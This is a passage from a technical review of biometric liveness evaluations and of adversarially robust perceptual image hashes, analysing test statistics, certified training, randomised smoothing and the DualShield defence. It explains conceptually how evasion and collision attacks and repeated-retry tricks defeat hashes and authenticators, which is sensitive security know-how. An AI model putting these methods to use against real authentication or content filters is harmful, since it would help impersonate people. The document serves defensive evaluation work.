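On iOS, Identy.io's system exceeded the 5% limit for refusing genuine users by about one percentage point. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) stresses that no other system stopped every attack and that class A attacks fooled several. Paravision (2026) announced that its product beat the best active system on both security and ease of use. Both statements can be true only if "best" means the best active system that met every limit, which was Idemia's.

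A system that stops expensive attacks may still miss cheap ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the company Aware's passive system blocked all of the expensive class C attacks but still exceeded the limit for attack presentation classification error rate (APCER). The attacks that got through must have been in class A or B. Aware's active system blocked everything in those two classes. Because a detector may recognise elaborate masks and still miss a good print, a buyer should look at the results for each class.

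An earlier DHS round showed the same trade-off between the two error rates. Two passive systems stopped every attack, but one of them refused too many genuine users on all three test phones, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. Most of the active systems refused older users noticeably more often, which an average BPCER does not show. The limit for refusing genuine users was 3% in that round, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, compared with 5% in RIVR.

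DHS announced in September 2026 that it would extend the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The results so far cover only what an attacker shows to a camera.

### The university benchmark

Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte run LivDet-Face, a competition with hidden test data, so companies cannot tune their software to it. In 2026, 11 teams submitted 19 programs for single images, 11 for video and one complete system. The organisers used ten types of presentation attack, including a new mask with make-up matched to skin tone.

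Incode won the video category with an ACER of 4.74%. The next team scored 8.94%. Because ACER averages the two error rates, Incode's APCER could have been between zero and about 9.5%. High-quality solid masks and skin-tone masks with hair were the hardest to detect. Mitek took the top three places in the image category but published no error rates in its announcement.

The best video entry in the 2024 edition had an ACER of 4.13%. This suggests that attacks and detectors are improving at a similar pace. It does not show that detectors got worse, because the organisers had added a new kind of mask.

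### How much zero successes can prove

Vendors often announce that a laboratory failed to fool their product even once. How much this reveals depends on the number of attempts. If an attack has a true success rate p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with zero successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

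(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 attempts, p is 0.99%. An attack that works one time in a hundred would fail 300 times in a row in about 5% of such tests, so a perfect score cannot rule it out. A simpler approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. At a success rate of 1%, someone who attacked 100 accounts once each would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the testers make ten masks and show each one 30 times. If a mask either always works or never does, they have made only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%.

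iBeta's *CMC ATI PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes a test of an application called Face Spoof Guard. The laboratory made 900 presentation attacks, 150 of each type, and none succeeded. Level 1 is the easiest of iBeta's three levels. According to Rijo, it allows attacks that take up to eight hours to build from readily available materials, typically photographs, paper masks and videos on a phone.

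Aware reported a similar result for injection attacks. BixeLab made 600 attempts using ten kinds of false media and four attack methods, ID Tech Wire (2026) reports, and none succeeded. These are the highest success rates that the two results still allow at 95% confidence:

| Test | Attempts | All attempts together | Each type of attack separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face Spoof Guard, presentation attacks | 900 | 0.33% | 2.0% |
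| Aware, injection attacks | 600 | 0.50% | 4.9% |

The last figure assumes that BixeLab divided its attempts equally among the ten kinds of media. The separate limits are more relevant because an attacker can choose the kind that works best. Repeated attempts with the same copy would raise all four limits.

Test results apply only to the kinds of attack the laboratory tried. The 900 failed attacks on Face Spoof Guard cannot be used to estimate how often it would accept silicone masks, which first appear at Level 2, or injected video. Burt (2026) reports in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that BixeLab also found no successful attack on Idemia's injection detection, but this result has the same limitation.

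### All eight apps and all five kits

Independent researchers who could choose their own methods got a very different result in 2026. Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months testing eight Android banking and fintech apps and five software kits that developers use to add biometric checks to apps. Laskov (2026), in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*, reports that every app and kit was vulnerable to at least one of their techniques. They presented the work, on synthetic identities and deepfakes, in a talk called *The Glass Perimeter*.

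This is compatible with the laboratories' perfect scores. A laboratory repeats a defined set of attacks on one product, whereas Borgogno and Bernardo needed to find only one weakness in each app they tested. Because these were finished apps, the weakness could also lie outside the liveness check. For instance, an app might determine on the phone whether the check succeeded, even though an attacker may control the phone. A bank can remove that weakness by determining the result on its own server, even if it uses the same kit.

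The result does not show how often the techniques work, since an app counts as vulnerable whether a technique succeeds every time or only rarely. It also does not show how many customers an attacker could impersonate, which depends on whether each attempt needs the victim's phone, a stolen photograph or only a name.

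## Training a hash with provable limits on error

Liveness checks and signed camera output control how a picture reaches the matcher, but the matcher itself must resist any perturbed file that gets through. PDQ and PhotoDNA are fixed formulas, whereas designers can train a neural-network hash to resist such files.

### Learning from attacked images

In adversarial training, the training program searches for the perturbation of each image that most changes the network's output, then adjusts the network to reduce that change. *ARIA Adversarially Robust Image Attribution for Content Provenance* (Andriushchenko, 2022) presented an early defence for networks that trace a picture to its source. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of training also made CLIP, a widely used image network, a better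 measure of how similar two pictures look.

DINOHash applies the method to a perceptual hash. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) presents the hash as a way to trace AI-generated pictures, and *DINOHash* describes its open-source release. The hash starts from DINOv2, a network trained to give cropped, blurred and recoloured copies of a picture similar embeddings. Principal component analysis, which ai.lock also uses, reduces the embedding from 768 numbers to 96 uncorrelated ones, and each becomes a 1 if it is positive and a 0 if not. The paper calls this step locality-sensitive hashing but describes no random directions like those in NeuralHash and ai.lock.

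The researchers' first attempt at adversarial training failed. They asked the network H to make the distance

D(H(x + δ), H(x))

as small as possible for the worst perturbation δ within the limit. The network learned to give every image the same hash, which makes the distance zero. They then replaced H(x) with H₀(x), the hash that the network gave before the training began. Since H₀ differs from image to image, a constant hash no longer scores well.

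After this training, DINOHash scored 62.0% under a white-box attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and 64.8% with a limit of 8/255, while NeuralHash scored 0.1% and 0.0%. The paper does not define the percentage. If it is the share of bits that stayed the same, the attack at 8/255 changed about 34 of the 96 bits, far more than the paper's example matching threshold of 8 bits. The score should not rise with the limit, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The attack evidently missed some of the stronger perturbations, so the true score at 8/255 is probably lower.

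DINOHash also withstands ordinary edits well. Singhi and colleagues imitated screenshots by cropping 20% from each side of AI-generated pictures and compressing them heavily, then applied further edits such as blurring. They report that 12% more bits survived on average than with the best earlier hashes and watermarks, though fine-tuning DINOHash on pictures from the same collection may have helped. They calculated the false accept rates instead of measuring them, treating the 96 bits as independent coin tosses. Uncorrelated numbers are not necessarily independent, and NeuralHash's collisions between faces show that such a calculation can be far off.

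Singhi and colleagues also claim that hashes are generally harder to attack than classifiers. They argue that an attacker can fool a classifier with 1,000 outputs by changing only the output for the correct class, but has to change at least 500 bits to fool a 1,000-bit hash. In their tests, attacks succeeded less often against longer hashes.

The argument overstates the difficulty of evasion. An attacker needs to change only enough bits to exceed the matching threshold, about 8% of them in the paper's example. A single perturbation also affects all the bits at once, so the attacker doesn't have to overcome each one separately. The argument works better for collisions, which require nearly all the bits to match.

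### Passing intervals through a network

Adversarial training protects against the perturbations that the training attack finds, but a better attack may find others. Certified training calculates a limit on the error that any perturbation of a given size can cause. The usual method is interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues applied to training in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training build on it.

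The method replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. If the input intervals have centres c and half-widths r, the output intervals have

centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, so the method simply applies it to both ends of each interval.

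A small invented network has inputs x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Its one hidden layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and applies ReLU to each. The output is y = h₁ − h₂.

| Number | Without an attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₂ after ReLU | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
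| y | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

ReLU does not change h₁ because its interval contains no negative numbers. The lowest value of y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, and the highest value is the highest h₁ minus the lowest h₂.

The interval for y is correct but too wide. For y to reach 0.2, h₁ would have to be 0.5, which requires x₁ = 0.3, and h₂ would have to be 0.3, which requires x₁ = 0.5. Since x₁ can't have both values, y never gets that low, and in fact it always stays between 0.4 and 0.8. If the matching threshold were a change of 0.25, no attack could succeed, because y can move by at most 0.2. The method could not prove this, since its interval allows a drop of 0.4. An image can therefore lack a certificate even when no attack on it would succeed.

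This excess width can grow with every layer. Linear bound propagation reduces it by using inequalities to bound each layer's values in terms of the inputs, but it takes more computation.

### How CertPHash learns

Yang and colleagues used both kinds of bound in CertPHash, which they describe as the first perceptual hash with certified training. CertPHash does not certify PDQ or PhotoDNA themselves. It trains a neural network to imitate one of them, using pictures labelled with the hashes that the original program gives them. The training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, with three terms:

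L = L_evasion + λ L_collision + μ L_functionality,

where λ and μ set the weight of the last two.

The anti-evasion term is an upper bound on the distance between the network's output for a perturbed picture and the original program's hash y. If f is the network and T a random edit such as a crop, a rotation or compression, the term limits

‖f(T(x) + δ) − y‖₁

for the worst allowed δ. The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute differences, which for binary codes is the Hamming distance. Reducing this bound trains the network to imitate the original hash and to resist perturbations at the same time.

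The anti-collision term compares different pictures. The program calculates a lower bound B on the distance between their hashes after a perturbation. The term is τ − B if B is below the matching threshold τ, and zero otherwise, so it pushes the hashes apart only until a perturbation can no longer make them match.

The functionality term keeps the intervals from widening too much between layers and balances the contributions of neurons that ReLU switches on and off. It applies only early in training, while the permitted perturbation grows from zero to its full size. Despite its name, the term does not directly measure whether the hash is useful, but the network recognised far fewer mirrored and cropped copies when trained without it. Removing the anti-collision term led to many more false accepts.

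Certified training took about five times as long as ordinary training on photographs, but slightly less time than adversarial training. It doesn't slow down the finished hash.

### Forward and inverse verification

After training, a separate program checks the network on test images. To certify an image against evasion, it gives every pixel value an interval of, for example, 8/255 on either side and calculates bounds on the resulting hash. If every hash within those bounds is within the matching threshold of the image's own hash, no perturbation of that size can cause a false reject. The certified no-evasion rate is the share of test images that pass.

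To certify against collisions, the program works backwards from hashes to pictures. It starts with all the hashes that would match image A and calculates a region that contains every picture that could produce one of them. It does the same for image B. If the two regions do not overlap, no picture can match both A and B. An overlap does not prove that such a picture exists, because the regions also include pictures whose hashes do not match.

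The definition of this collision test leaves out pairs whose hashes already match without an attack. It therefore says nothing about natural collisions.

### The certified rates

Yang and colleagues report a certified no-evasion rate of 100% and a no-collision rate of 95.41% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 0.01% and 0% for adversarial training. The 100% rate is for a network that imitates PhotoDNA on photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. The 95.41% rate is for a much smaller network that imitates PDQ on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, because inverse verification was too slow for the larger network. The smaller network also had a no-evasion rate of 99.9%. Nobody has certified the larger network against collisions.

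In the collision result, the 8/255 limit refers instead to the size of perturbation used in training. The inverse check covered pictures within 96/255 of each digit, a restriction the researchers needed to get tight bounds.

The low rates for adversarial training mostly reflect what the program could prove. Yang and colleagues also ran white-box attacks, which allow a direct comparison. These are the results for the photograph networks:

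| Training | Certified no-evasion at 8/255 | Successful evasion attacks | Successful collision attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Adversarial | 0.01% | 68.8% | 21.7% |
| CertPHash | 100% | 1.0% | 18.7% |

The evasion attacks changed images by slightly more than 8/255 on average, so CertPHash's 1.0% does not contradict its certificate. The collision attacks made changes about three times as large. CertPHash resisted evasion much better than adversarial training did. The two were nearly equal against collisions on photographs, but CertPHash did clearly better on digits, at 21.4% compared with 57.0% for adversarial training.

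*CTBench*, a benchmark of certified training for classifiers, gives another reason for caution about such comparisons. It found that the advantage of newer methods shrank considerably when the older ones were tuned as carefully.

### Clean and edited images

A certificate for small pixel changes does not cover a rotation or a crop, so Yang and colleagues tested ordinary edits separately. They measured how well the distance between hashes distinguished a photograph paired with its own edited copy from a photograph paired with an edited copy of a different one. Across 16 kinds of edit, CertPHash had an average AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect separation, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash. CertPHash stayed above 0.95 for rotations of up to 32 degrees, but fell to 0.84 when a crop halved the image's width and height.

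The 0.98 is for a network trained against perturbations of 1/255. Its certified rate at 8/255 was 79.5%, and the 100% rate came from a different network. Still, stronger protection seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. In another test, on explicit images and celebrity portraits, the average AUC was 0.914 for a network trained at 1/255 and 0.911 for one trained at 8/255, compared with 0.802 for NeuralHash.

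A high AUC does not guarantee a low false accept rate, because AUC depends only on the order of the distances. Suppose edited copies differ from their originals by 5 bits and unrelated pictures differ by 40. The AUC is then 1, but at a matching threshold of 90 every pair matches, including the unrelated ones. Yang and colleagues report false accept rates close to zero, but they measured them at the threshold that best separated the pairs, not at the fixed threshold used for the certificates.

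### A hash that matches everything

In 2026, Sun and colleagues measured false accepts at a fixed threshold. They drew 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures from 100 ImageNet photographs and tested eight neural-network hashes on them, including two versions of CertPHash. The CertPHash version based on PDQ matched all 2,000 pairs, and the one based on PhotoDNA matched 5.9%. None of the other six hashes matched more than 0.15%.

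A hash that matches everything cannot be evaded. If H(x) is the same code for every picture, then

D(H(x), H(x + δ)) = 0 ≤ τ

for every perturbation, and the certified no-evasion rate is 100%. The collision test cannot expose the problem, because it leaves out pairs that already match, and here that is all of them. An authenticator built on such a hash would let in anyone with any picture. DINOHash's first training objective produced exactly this result. CertPHash's labels and anti-collision term should discourage it, but they may not prevent it if the network finds no better way to keep its bounds tight.

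The PDQ-based version never distinguished unrelated photographs at the chosen threshold because their hashes were too close together. Its output did vary, since very large white-box perturbations evaded it in the retest.

The retest differed from the original evaluation in several ways:

| | CertPHash on photographs | CertPHash on digits | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hash | PhotoDNA | PDQ | Both |
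| Test images | COCO, 64 by 64 pixels | MNIST, 28 by 28 pixels | ImageNet, 512 by 512 pixels |
| Matching threshold | Total difference of 1,800 | 90 of 256 bits | 20% of the bits |

The threshold cannot explain PDQ's false accepts. Twenty per cent of 256 bits is 51, which is stricter than the 90 that Yang and colleagues used, so every falsely accepted pair would also have matched at their setting. Their threshold of 90 is three times PDQ's recommended 30, which makes a no-evasion certificate easier to obtain.

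The choice of network might explain the failure on photographs that Sun and colleagues report. Yang and colleagues evaluated a PDQ-based network only on handwritten digits, and the instructions for their released software list PhotoDNA-based networks for photographs but no PDQ-based ones. Sun and colleagues do not state which network they tested or whether they trained their own. If they used one trained on digits, its failure on photographs would be unsurprising and would be little evidence about the training method.

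A second measurement supports the finding for PDQ, though the team behind it shares three members with the first. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues hashed 1,000 COCO photographs and calculated the average entropy per bit, which is 1 if every bit is set for half the photographs and 0 if no bit differs between photographs. PDQ scored 1.00. CertPHash's PDQ-based networks scored 0.50 when trained at the smaller of two perturbation limits and 0.43 at the larger.

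These averages limit how far apart the hashes can be. At 0.43, the hashes of two photographs differ on average in about 41 of their 256 bits if every bit is equally skewed toward 0 or 1, and in about 55 if some bits are split evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest never change. At 0.50, the range is 50 to 64. An average pair of unrelated photographs would therefore match at the threshold of 90. Some pairs should still have exceeded the retest's limit of 51, so the two studies may have used different networks, or the hashes may have varied even less on ImageNet.

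The evidence against the PhotoDNA-based version is weaker. Its output is 144 numbers, and it is unclear how a threshold of 20% of the bits applies to them. If Sun and colleagues meant 20% of the largest possible total difference, their threshold was 7,344, about four times as lenient as the original 1,800. A stricter setting might then remove most of the false accepts.

Yang and colleagues' test on explicit images also suggests a lower rate. They compared each of 6,000 portraits with the closest of 6,000 explicit images, and perturbations of up to 4/255 produced no matches. If 5.9% of unrelated pairs matched by chance, almost every portrait would have matched at least one explicit image before the attack. But the researchers may have left out pairs that already matched, and portraits may be unusually easy to tell from explicit images.

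If the 5.9% false accept rate is right, it is far too high for either use. About one stranger in 17 could log in with an arbitrary picture and, assuming independent comparisons, more than 99% of harmless pictures would match at least one entry in a database of 100. The certificates against evasion can still be valid, but their usefulness depends on the false accept rate at the same matching threshold, and Yang and colleagues did not publish that rate for unaltered photographs.

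Jiang and colleagues propose a way to strengthen PDQ without training a network. Most of PDQ's wave strengths are close to the median, so small perturbations easily flip their bits, while a few are far from it. Their method mixes the 256 strengths with a fixed random rotation before comparing them with the median, which spreads the few large values over all the bits. Within the same ℓ2 limit, attacks flipped up to 71% fewer bits than with earlier hashes, even though the white-box attacker knew the rotation. The entropy per bit stayed at 1.00, but this does not measure dependence between bits. The method does not yet have a certificate.

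## Randomised matching and protected reference images

A platform may be unable to retrain because it already holds a large database of PDQ hashes or licenses a network that it cannot change. Several defences therefore keep the trained model but change the bits it releases, the way it compares images, or the reference image itself.

### Flipping hash bits on purpose

Madden and colleagues proposed flipping a random share of the hash bits, to add to the noise that already hinders a black-box attacker. They repeated their evasion test with 10% of the bits flipped. These are the success rates of the best attack without and with the defence:

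| Share of bits the attack had to change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% → 100% | 64% → 0% | 99% → 21% |
| 20% | 100% → 99% | 10% → 0% | 77% → 5% |
| 30% | 92% → 27% | 1% → 0% | 28% → 2% |

The defence worked well for PDQ and NeuralHash but hardly at all for PhotoDNA at the two lower settings. Slight changes in brightness can flip many bits of PhotoDNA's binary code, so the attacker probably needs little guidance. Flipping 30% of the bits instead of 10% changed the best results by at most two percentage points.

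The paper does not measure how the flips affect genuine matches. If a filter compared altered hashes, an exact copy of a picture would differ from its PDQ reference in about 26 bits, just under the recommended matching threshold of 30. A thumbnail, which normally differs in 18 bits, would differ in about 40 and fail to match. The service would therefore have to compare the true hashes and show outsiders only the altered ones. A company can do this on its own server, but that does not stop an attacker who has a copy of the software, and anyone can run PDQ.

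The flips can also make it harder to reconstruct a picture from a stolen hash. For PhotoDNA hashes of varied photographs, flipping 30% of the bits reduced the structural similarity between the reconstruction and the original from 0.41 to 0.21, but flipping 10% made no difference.

### Making every bit equally hard to flip

RD-PHash, the method from Jiang and colleagues that mixes PDQ's wave strengths before turning them into bits, does not depend on secrecy. If z is the list of strengths, the method replaces it with

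z̃ = Rz,

where R is a random rotation that the designer chooses once and then keeps. A rotation preserves the sum of the squared strengths, and on average each new strength receives an equal share of that sum.

An invented hash with two strengths, 8 and 1, and a cut-off of 0 shows the effect. An attacker can flip the second bit with a change of size 1. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the strengths into (8 + 1)/√2 = 6.4 and (8 − 1)/√2 = 4.9, so flipping a bit now takes a change of at least 4.9. Flipping both bits takes a change of √(8² + 1²) = 8.1 before and after the rotation.

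The method therefore helps most against evasion, where the attacker can choose the bits that are easiest to flip. A collision requires flipping particular bits, and the rotation does not raise the average squared perturbation needed to flip a randomly chosen half of the hash. Jiang and colleagues tested only evasion, on 400 images, with white-box and black-box attackers. They consider this a conservative test because evasion is easier than collision, but the reduction of up to 71% in flipped bits may not carry over to collisions.

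The rotation did not make the hash worse at recognising copies with ordinary edits. In a test on 1,000 photographs, it improved recognition of cropped and rotated copies. But the new hashes do not match old PDQ hashes, and converting a stored hash requires the original image, because the bits do not record how strong each wave was.

### Deciding by a majority of noisy comparisons

Randomised smoothing works with any model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied it to image classifiers. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

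Image matching has only two possible answers, match or no match. Suppose a noisy copy of the query matches the reference with probability p > ½. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the query, and a fraction p of them lie in the region of images that match. Adding a perturbation δ to the query moves the whole cloud by a distance ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 norm of δ.

How much the matching share can fall depends on the shape of that region. Nobody knows the shape for a large network, so the proof assumes the worst one. This is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with every image beyond it failing to match. Only the noise in the direction of δ then matters, and it has standard deviation σ. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the matching side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from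 the centre. After the move, the matching share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above ½ as long as the number in the outer brackets is positive. No perturbation smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can therefore change the majority decision, and R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.10, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the formula gives:

| Share of noisy copies that match (p) | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius |
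|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.128 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.233 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 0.309 |

At p = 99%, for example, a perturbation of size 0.1 could reduce the matching share to no less than 91%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about the network.

More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In tests on ImageNet, the network classified 67% of pictures correctly with σ at 0.25 and 44% with σ at 1.

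An earlier method for image search averages the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, proved that a small perturbation can move this average only a limited distance. If d is how much closer the query's embedding is to the nearest correct reference than to the nearest wrong one, and F is the greatest possible length of an embedding, the certified radius is

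2σΦ⁻¹(½ + d/(8F)).

Since d cannot exceed 2F, the radius is at most 1.35σ, or 0.135 with σ at 0.10. The result guarantees that the closest reference will still be of the right kind. It does not cover rejecting a query whose closest reference is too far away, which an authenticator must also do.

### DualShield

DualShield (Sun et al., August 2026) applies smoothing to perceptual hashes. For each comparison, the matcher adds fresh noise to both the reference image and the query image, hashes them, and checks whether at most 20% of the bits differ. It does this 100 times to find the majority decision and another 5,000 times to calculate the certified radius.

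The proof treats the two images as one list of numbers. Since the attacker can change only the query's half of the list, the perturbation has the same ℓ2 size as before and the formula for R still applies.

The second part of DualShield, called hardening, alters each reference image before its owner publishes it. It changes each colour value by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, so that altered copies match the image more reliably while unrelated pictures still don't match. Attackers can then download only the hardened image, so their alterations start further from the edge of the matching region.

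The researchers tested eight neural-network hashes on photographs from ImageNet and COCO and on AI-generated images. Averaged over all hashes and three perturbation limits, the white-box attack success rate fell from 98.6% to 43.8% with smoothing alone and to 11.8% with both parts. Smoothing alone hardly affected the black-box rate, which fell from 20.6% to 18.0%, but using both parts reduced it to 1.3%.

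The white-box results depended heavily on the size of the perturbation:

| Largest ℓ2 size | Undefended | Smoothing | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 180 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |

The middle limit is close to the 0.10 per pixel that Jain et al. and Madden et al. used in their evasion tests. At the largest limit, the attack damages the picture severely, with an average structural similarity to the reference of about 0.2, so the 30.8% rate there is less worrying than it would be for an invisible change.

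The averages include the two versions of CertPHash, which no attack evaded once smoothing was added. One of them is useless as a hash because it matched every pair of unrelated pictures. Without the two versions, the average white-box success rate falls from 100% to 58.4% with smoothing and to 15.8% with both parts. At the largest limit, it is 41%. DualShield still makes a large difference, but a smaller one than in the headline figures.

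The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier randomised defence that withstood the best attacks of its time but failed once attackers accounted for its random changes. Sun and colleagues gave their white-box attacker full knowledge of DualShield, but their description of the attack does not mention averaging over the matcher's noise. Their black-box attacker had at most 1,500 queries per picture, compared with about 5,000 in Madden and colleagues' test and the millions that Jain and colleagues allowed.

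### The ceiling on the certified radius

Sun and colleagues report an average certified radius of 0.2993 for seven of the eight hashes and 0.2987 for NeuralHash. The radii are this close because the measurement has a ceiling. The hashes are unlikely to be equally robust, since their designs differ so much and the white-box attacks at the largest limit succeeded on 3% of pictures with one of the seven hashes and on 98% with another.

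Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. Even if all n noisy comparisons match, p could be slightly below 1. If α is the accepted risk of overestimating p, the bound is α^(1/n) and the largest radius the program can report is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

DualShield used σ = 0.10, n = 5,000 and α = 0.001. These settings limit the bound on p to 0.99862, so the largest radius it could certify was 0.2993. For seven hashes, nearly every noisy comparison must have matched, so their true radii could be larger. Increasing the sample to 100,000 comparisons would raise the largest certifiable radius only to 0.381.

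With smoothing alone, the six hashes other than CertPHash stayed below the ceiling and showed real differences. Their average radii ranged from 0.169 for NeuralHash to 0.277 for HybridHash, a network designed for image search. Hardening raised all six to about the ceiling.

### How small a radius of 0.3 is

The study used colour images of 512 by 512 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Each image has 786,432 values, so an ℓ2 size of 0.3 spread evenly over them comes to 0.3/√786,432 = 0.00034 per value. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, that is 0.09 of a step. (For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would be 0.2 of a step.) The other changes in the study were far larger:

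| Change to the image | ℓ2 size | Typical change per value, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Rounding every value to a whole step | about 1 | 0.29 |
| Smallest attack limit | 40 | 12 |
| Hardening, at most | 56 | 16 |
| Noise that the matcher adds | about 89 | 26 |
| Largest attack limit | 180 | 52 |

Saving a resized picture as an ordinary file rounds its values to whole steps, which can change the picture by about three times the certified radius. If an attacker changes values by one step each, the certificate covers changes to about 5,800 values, or 0.7% of them. The certificate does not rule out invisible attacks, since an attacker could change every value by one step without anyone noticing.

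The smallest attack limit was more than 130 times the certified radius. The low success rate at that limit is useful evidence about the attacks Sun and colleagues tried, but the proof does not guarantee that a better attack would also fail.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that certified radii are often too small to exclude imperceptible changes, and that a certificate shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. For example, in DualShield, the CertPHash version that matched all unrelated pictures also reached a radius of 0.2993, more than double the 0.1282 from its own verification method, so a false accept by this hash could also have a certificate.

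### What the protection costs

Hardening made several hashes worse at recognising images after ordinary edits. Sun and colleagues tested seven kinds of edit, including compression, blurring, cropping and rotation, and reported results for the mildest setting of each. The table shows how often an edited copy no longer matched, and the average structural similarity between the original and hardened reference images.

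| Hash | Failures, undefended | Failures with DualShield | Similarity after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.74 |
| DINOHash | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.70 |
| HybridHash | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.73 |
| SSCD | 0.5% | 23.6% | 0.68 |
| SimDINO | 0.1% | 8.9% | 0.64 |
| ViT2Hash | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.63 |
| CertPHash, from PhotoDNA | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| CertPHash, from PDQ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.99 |

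The 23.6% average for SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, includes much higher rates for some edits. Cropping the picture to 90% of its width and height prevented a match in 79.3% of cases, and rotating it by 2 degrees prevented one in 69.0%. Smoothing alone caused about a third of these copies to fail, and hardening more than doubled that share. Compression and changes in brightness caused no failures with DualShield. An attacker could therefore often evade protected SSCD by cropping the picture.

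The paper calls the hardening imperceptible but also reports visible changes in texture for DINOHash and HybridHash. Measured by structural similarity, hardening changed the reference images for SimDINO and ViT2Hash about as much as the smallest white-box attack changed unprotected images. An artist might not accept such changes in a published work. Weaker hardening would preserve the image better but give less protection.

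Hardening also requires control over publication. A photographer can harden a new picture before putting it online, but cannot recall copies of an old one. A charity that lists abuse images did not publish them, so it could not harden them beforehand. If the charity shares only hashes, a platform cannot add noise to the reference images either.

Another obstacle is that certifying one pair takes 5,100 comparisons, each between noisy copies of the two images, although a service could reuse the noisy copies of a query image for several references. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes even about 2,000 runs per image as often too much computation. Its alternative for image classifiers needs one run for the certificate, plus 50 in the paper's experiments to choose the label. At a radius of 0.14, it certified 56% of ImageNet images,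 compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

The less resource-intensive certificate guarantees only that, on average, the system approves a changed decision for at most 5% of future images. That may be enough for a filter, but an attacker who can choose which account to target could look for one where the certificate is wrong.

### Why little of this carries over to an authenticator

The certified radius protects a genuine query from perturbations meant to stop it matching. Users usually want their queries to match, so this protection matters mainly if someone else can tamper with the image before it reaches the matcher. The proof also assumes a fixed reference image, so it does not cover an attacker who influences enrolment.

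An impostor wants a false accept instead. The same formula can certify that a rejected picture will still fail to match after a small change, but Sun and colleagues report radii only for genuine pairs and did not test deliberate collisions. Such a certificate would not stop an impostor anyway, because the submitted picture does not have to stay within 0.3 of any particular image.

Random decisions also make retries more useful to an impostor. Suppose 45% of the noisy comparisons for an impostor's picture match the reference. A majority vote over 100 comparisons will usually reject the picture, but about 13% of such votes will accept it by chance. If the impostor can submit the same picture ten times, the chance of at least one false accept is about 76%.

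Lucas and colleagues call this advantage the "Nag Factor". Using the same noise for every decision removes it. In their tests on small pictures, smoothing with fixed noise was about as robust as smoothing with fresh noise once the program combined around five copies. But Sun and colleagues' proof assumes fresh noise, so using fixed noise would require a different proof. Counting thousands of votes or locking the account after a few failures would also reduce the advantage.

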